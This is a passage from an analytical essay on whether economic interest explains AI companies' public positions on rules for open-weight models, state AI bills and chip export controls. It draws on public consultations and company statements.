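Other choices would raise the total. Google counts as a seller of closed models here, but it also earns a lot from cloud computing. If it counted as a cloud company, open models would complement its business and both of its misses would become hits, bringing the total to 32. All the positions were public before anyone made these predictions, so the exact score matters less than which predictions missed.

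Economic interest correctly predicts 12 of the 20 positions scored for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral, and all 18 scored for the other seven companies. One reason may be that a chip seller or an application firm usually has one large stake in a rule, while a developer may both lose from the rule's costs and gain from its effect on rivals. A small error in estimating either the loss or the gain can then reverse the prediction.

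### Why OpenAI, Google and SpaceX defended open models

Three companies that sell closed models signed the July letter against early limits on open weights. A plausible reason Google and SpaceX signed is that closed models are only part of their business. Both also rent out computing power. Google publishes the open Gemma models, and SpaceX was about to complete its purchase of Cursor, which relied on a Chinese open model.

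OpenAI has less of a business in open models, but signing the letter was a smaller reversal than it seemed. On the day the letter came out, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "glad to see" the support for open models, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Elon Musk wrote that the letter had his "full support", although SpaceX had not signed. OpenAI and SpaceX may therefore have been missing from the first list partly because of timing.

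OpenAI had also taken a similar position before. OpenAI (2024) told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, that there are "many paths to safe and beneficial AI". It also said it believed in the promise of open-source AI, but that keeping its own models closed had let it fix risks it discovered after release. In 2025 it told the White House that choosing between open and closed models was "a false choice". Both statements came before Kimi K3 was a competitor and before anyone could criticise OpenAI for not signing the letter.

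OpenAI may also have feared that a ban would set a precedent for its own models, but that fear can't have been enough by itself to make a company sign. Anthropic had as much reason as almost any company to fear a precedent, since the government had just forced it to switch off two models. It opposed a ban but still refused to sign.

Relations with the government also explain this case poorly. Axios notes that David Sacks championed open-weight models while other officials accused Chinese developers of copying American ones. A company that wanted to please the administration would not have known which side to take.

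Meta's position counts as correctly predicted because advertising earns most of its AI revenue and cheap models help it sell advertising. A prediction based on Muse Spark, its newest flagship, would have been the opposite, because that model was closed and competed with open models. Meta may have wanted to keep the option of releasing future models openly. It also still had Llama models in use, and changing its public position would have invited questions about why it had promoted them.

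### Why three developers surprised observers on SB 1047

OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 even though they could have met its testing requirements more cheaply than most competitors. Both may have wanted a single national rule. Carvão and colleagues report that in 2025 both companies asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws. But OpenAI later supported three state laws, so it can't have opposed SB 1047 only because it was a state bill. The bill's heavy penalties and shutdown requirement probably mattered too, and a table that records only support or opposition doesn't capture such reasons.

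Musk supported the bill although xAI was young and had little revenue to cover its costs. His belief in regulation is a good explanation, since he told American governors in 2017 that AI needed it, six years before he founded xAI. He was also suing OpenAI in August 2024 and may have liked a bill that OpenAI opposed. But the bill would have imposed the same duties on xAI, so using it against OpenAI would have been expensive.

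Mistral is a French company, so it had to obey the AI Act in its home market whether or not it signed the EU code. It signed because the code was a clearer way to comply.

Staff pressure doesn't clearly explain any of the eight misses. The best evidence for it is that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned political donation after employees objected. The money was his own, and the company's position on state laws didn't change. Employees may have more influence in private, but outsiders would rarely see it.

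### Why Anthropic's positions are hard to read

Six of Anthropic's seven clear positions match both its commercial interest and its stated views on safety. Chip controls, for example, could both slow its Chinese competitors and keep powerful AI from an authoritarian government. Anthropic's support for these measures therefore provides almost no evidence about its motives.

Suppose an observer thinks Anthropic is equally likely to choose its positions for profit or for safety. If both motives make Anthropic equally likely to support a rule, its support leaves the odds at 50-50, even after six such positions.

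The Massachusetts reviews are more useful evidence of motive because Anthropic supported duties that went beyond what it already did. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer that cared only about profit would support them, and an 80% chance that one that cared only about safety would. An observer who initially thought the two motives equally likely should then think it 80% likely that safety was the motive.

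But a profit-seeking developer might also expect the reviews to reassure customers or hurt less careful rivals. If that raises its chance of supporting them to 50%, the observer's estimate falls to about 62%. These percentages are invented, and a real company can have both motives, but the example shows how much the conclusion depends on how one expects a profit-seeking company to act.

Anthropic also opposed a ban on Chinese models, even though the ban would have removed competitors. Counting that as opposition to limits on open weights would add a ninth failed prediction. The table lists Anthropic's position as mixed, however, because the company also wants compulsory tests that some open models might fail.

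### Positions that came before the interest

A position is easier to attribute to belief rather than economic interest if the company or its leader held it before they could profit from it. Musk's support for AI regulation is an example, because he called for rules long before he owned xAI.

Anthropic's record on open weights is harder to judge. When the NTIA asked about open models in early 2024, Anthropic already sold closed ones but did not ask for restrictions. Open models were then around 12 to 18 months behind, according to Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*. By March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some weights.

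That change fits both commercial interest and concern about safety, because open models had become stronger competitors and stronger models can do more harm. Competition was even stronger in July 2026, yet Anthropic opposed a ban, so its demands did not simply grow with competition.

### Positions that cost money

A company's position is better evidence of its beliefs when it costs the company money. The Massachusetts reviews that Anthropic supports would perhaps not cost it much. If each review cost $5 million and there were three a year, the total would be less than 0.05% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. A bad public report could cost far more in lost sales, though Anthropic may expect to do well in the reviews. The roughly $40 million it gave to a political network that favours stricter rules is a bigger sacrifice, but it may also buy influence over what those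 rules say.

The June order was a harder test because it stopped Anthropic from selling a model. Anthropic objected on grounds of fairness and evidence, so its objection doesn't show that it would fight every such rule. But it has no record of supporting a binding rule that took away a large part of its sales.

Signing the open-weights letter cost OpenAI little, because hundreds of other companies also opposed restrictions and one more signature was unlikely to change the outcome. If a ban on Chinese models would have been worth $1 billion to OpenAI, and its signature reduced the chance of a ban by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected cost of signing was $1 million. OpenAI could therefore have signed even if it would have privately welcomed a ban.

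### Positions that change with the business

OpenAI changed its practice as its need for money grew. In 2015 it promised to collaborate freely and share any patents with the world. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise capital, and afterwards it built mainly closed models, as Aaronson (2025) recounts in *Talking to a Brick Wall*. OpenAI has given both commercial and safety reasons for this, saying that competitors might copy open models and that it could not keep them safe.

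Meta made a similar change in 2026, when it began offering access to a closed flagship model. In 2025, it had told the White House that open-source AI was the foundation of American leadership.

OpenAI and Meta both changed their release practices as their businesses changed, but neither changed its public position on other companies' open models. OpenAI has defended an open ecosystem since at least 2024, and Meta signed the July letter three months after it released Muse Spark. A company can support the right to publish weights without publishing its own. Three months may also have been too short for Meta's lobbying to reflect its new release practice.

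### What organisations with nothing to sell think

Most non-profits don't sell models or chips, so they are a useful comparison. Microsoft's August copy of the open-weights letter includes Mozilla, EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation. They took the same position as Nvidia, so a company could hold that position sincerely even if it profits from it.

Some of these groups are not independent of the industry. Member companies provide much of the Linux Foundation's money, and EleutherAI publishes its own open models. A civil-liberties group such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is a better comparison. According to Hyperdimensional, the ACLU supported open models in the 2024 NTIA consultation because of their benefits for civil rights and transparency.

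Mozilla also took its position before Kimi K3 started the dispute. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* records that Mozilla helped draft a joint letter for the NTIA consultation. New America's Open Technology Institute (2024) asked the NTIA to encourage a strong open-source AI ecosystem.

Other non-profits disagreed. In its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, stressed that releasing weights cannot be undone. Hyperdimensional found that almost all the organisations asking for a ban or severe limits were non-profits concerned with AI safety. People with and without a product to protect therefore support open models, but demands for strict limits came mostly from groups that would gain no sales from such limits.

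OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for restrictions on open weights in 2024, while groups that sold nothing did. This weakens the claim that closed developers invented the case against open weights to protect their sales, though they could still have welcomed restrictions that others requested.

### What the 2024 consultation on open weights measured

The NTIA consultation is the best early record of who wanted limits on open weights. The agency asked 52 questions and accepted comments from 20 February to 27 March 2024. After removing duplicates, Aaronson counted 326 comments, of which 241 came from individuals, 30 from firms, 25 from research bodies, 17 from non-profits, nine from trade associations and four from others.

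Aaronson sorted the respondents by how they described themselves, but she did not count support for openness by type of organisation because she was studying whether the government listened. She reports that most respondents supported open models, often while naming risks, and that most of them skipped the bulk of the questions.

The newsletter Hyperdimensional looked at positions more directly by giving 332 comments to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in one prompt. Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus both estimated that about 80% favoured open models. The newsletter's author thought 70% was closer but did not check the comments by hand. He had submitted a comment himself and opposed SB 1047, so he was not neutral. The estimate is good enough to show that a clear majority favoured open models, but not to compare kinds of company.

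The majority also doesn't represent the public, because people who answer government consultations usually have a stake or a strong opinion. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 23% supported open-sourcing powerful AI models and 47% opposed it.

The mix of respondents depends on how a government asks. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) reports that firms sent 9% of the American comments but 24% of the published submissions to a 2023 Australian consultation on AI. A change in overall support between consultations may therefore reflect a difference in who replied.

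A researcher could test the effect of economic interest with the NTIA comments by comparing the 30 firms with the 17 non-profits. If 80% of the firms and 50% of the non-profits supported open models, the gap would be just large enough to be unlikely by chance. A smaller gap could be due to chance. The researcher would also need to separate the firms into chips, cloud computing, closed models and applications, which would leave only a few companies in each group.

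### What the 2025 consultation on the AI Action Plan measured

The White House received far more replies, 10,068 in all, when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in February and March 2025. Carvão and colleagues examined them all with Gemini 1.5 Flash and read 45 closely. After discarding 485 as off-topic or too vague, they had 16 submissions from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from what they called civil society.

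Gemini gave each submission up to two of six labels, such as "Accelerationist" for those that wanted fast AI development and few rules, or "Safety Advocate" for those that stressed catastrophic risk. In an initial check, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 99% of institution types and 85% of the labels. The labels were therefore fairly repeatable, though both models could have made the same mistakes.

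Carvão and colleagues found that technology companies broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation but disagreed about how to achieve this. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed. Microsoft and IBM said more about trust and documentation, and investors wanted the fewest rules. Among the large companies, Anthropic was the clearest advocate of compulsory safety tests. The researchers conclude that positions vary with business model, size and strategic advantage.

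The study's data fit that conclusion but don't test it, because the researchers didn't record how each company earns its money. The labels also describe a company's arguments better than its position on a rule. The researchers instructed Gemini to treat talk of export controls as a sign of a "National Security Hawk". A company that opposed the controls to preserve American leadership could therefore get the same label as one that supported them. Meta and Anthropic both appear in the study's discussion of security hawks, although they disagreed about export controls on weights.

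The study also says that Amazon saw openness as a security risk. The passage it quotes from Amazon's 2025 submission is about using AI for cyber defence and doesn't mention open models. Amazon signed the letter defending open weights a year later. It may have changed its position, but the study may also have misread the submission.

Some of these problems are easy to fix. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to extract individual recommendations from the same 10,068 submissions into a searchable database. Researchers could code support for one rule at a time and then match each company with its sources of revenue. The business categories would be less arbitrary if they used standard federal industry codes, which Tran and colleagues already use to help classify the organisations that comment on AI rules.

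Companies' positions are easier to compare when they answer the same questions. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) uses a European Commission consultation in which respondents rated possible requirements from 1 to 5, and averages six answers to measure how strict a law each respondent wanted. Companies can still answer a questionnaire strategically, but in an open letter or a free-form comment they can also leave out subjects they find awkward.

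### What a dozen companies can establish

Twelve companies are too few to measure how much each part of a business affects its position. The predictions use seven factors, and even if each had only two possible values, there would be 128 combinations, of which twelve companies could cover at most twelve. Even in a sample this small, though, one clear exception would disprove the claim that economic interest always determines a company's position, and Musk's support for SB 1047 comes close to being one.

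The 38 positions are not independent. Nvidia opposed both the diffusion rule and the GAIN AI Act because they would have limited its exports, so correctly predicting the second position adds little evidence beyond the first. Some of the companies also have stakes in others. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Mistral and Replit, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia own shares in Anthropic.

Larger studies can separate causes better. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) matches the public positions of 836 companies on nine topics with their lobbying and campaign donations. It isn't about AI rules, and there are too few frontier developers for a study of that size. But a similar study could compare hundreds of chip, cloud and application companies.

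For the largest companies, the most useful evidence is often how one company reacts to two similar rules. Microsoft took opposite positions on the diffusion rule and the GAIN AI Act, which fits its interests but is hard to explain by belief. A strong belief in either limiting chip exports or free trade should have led it to take the same position on both.

Companies' comments on the rule on rented computing are due in January 2027, so their positions can be predicted before then. Based on the three questions, Nvidia and Microsoft are likely to object to the rule, and Anthropic is likely to support it. The prediction is least certain for Microsoft, because it could also gain customers from the rule.
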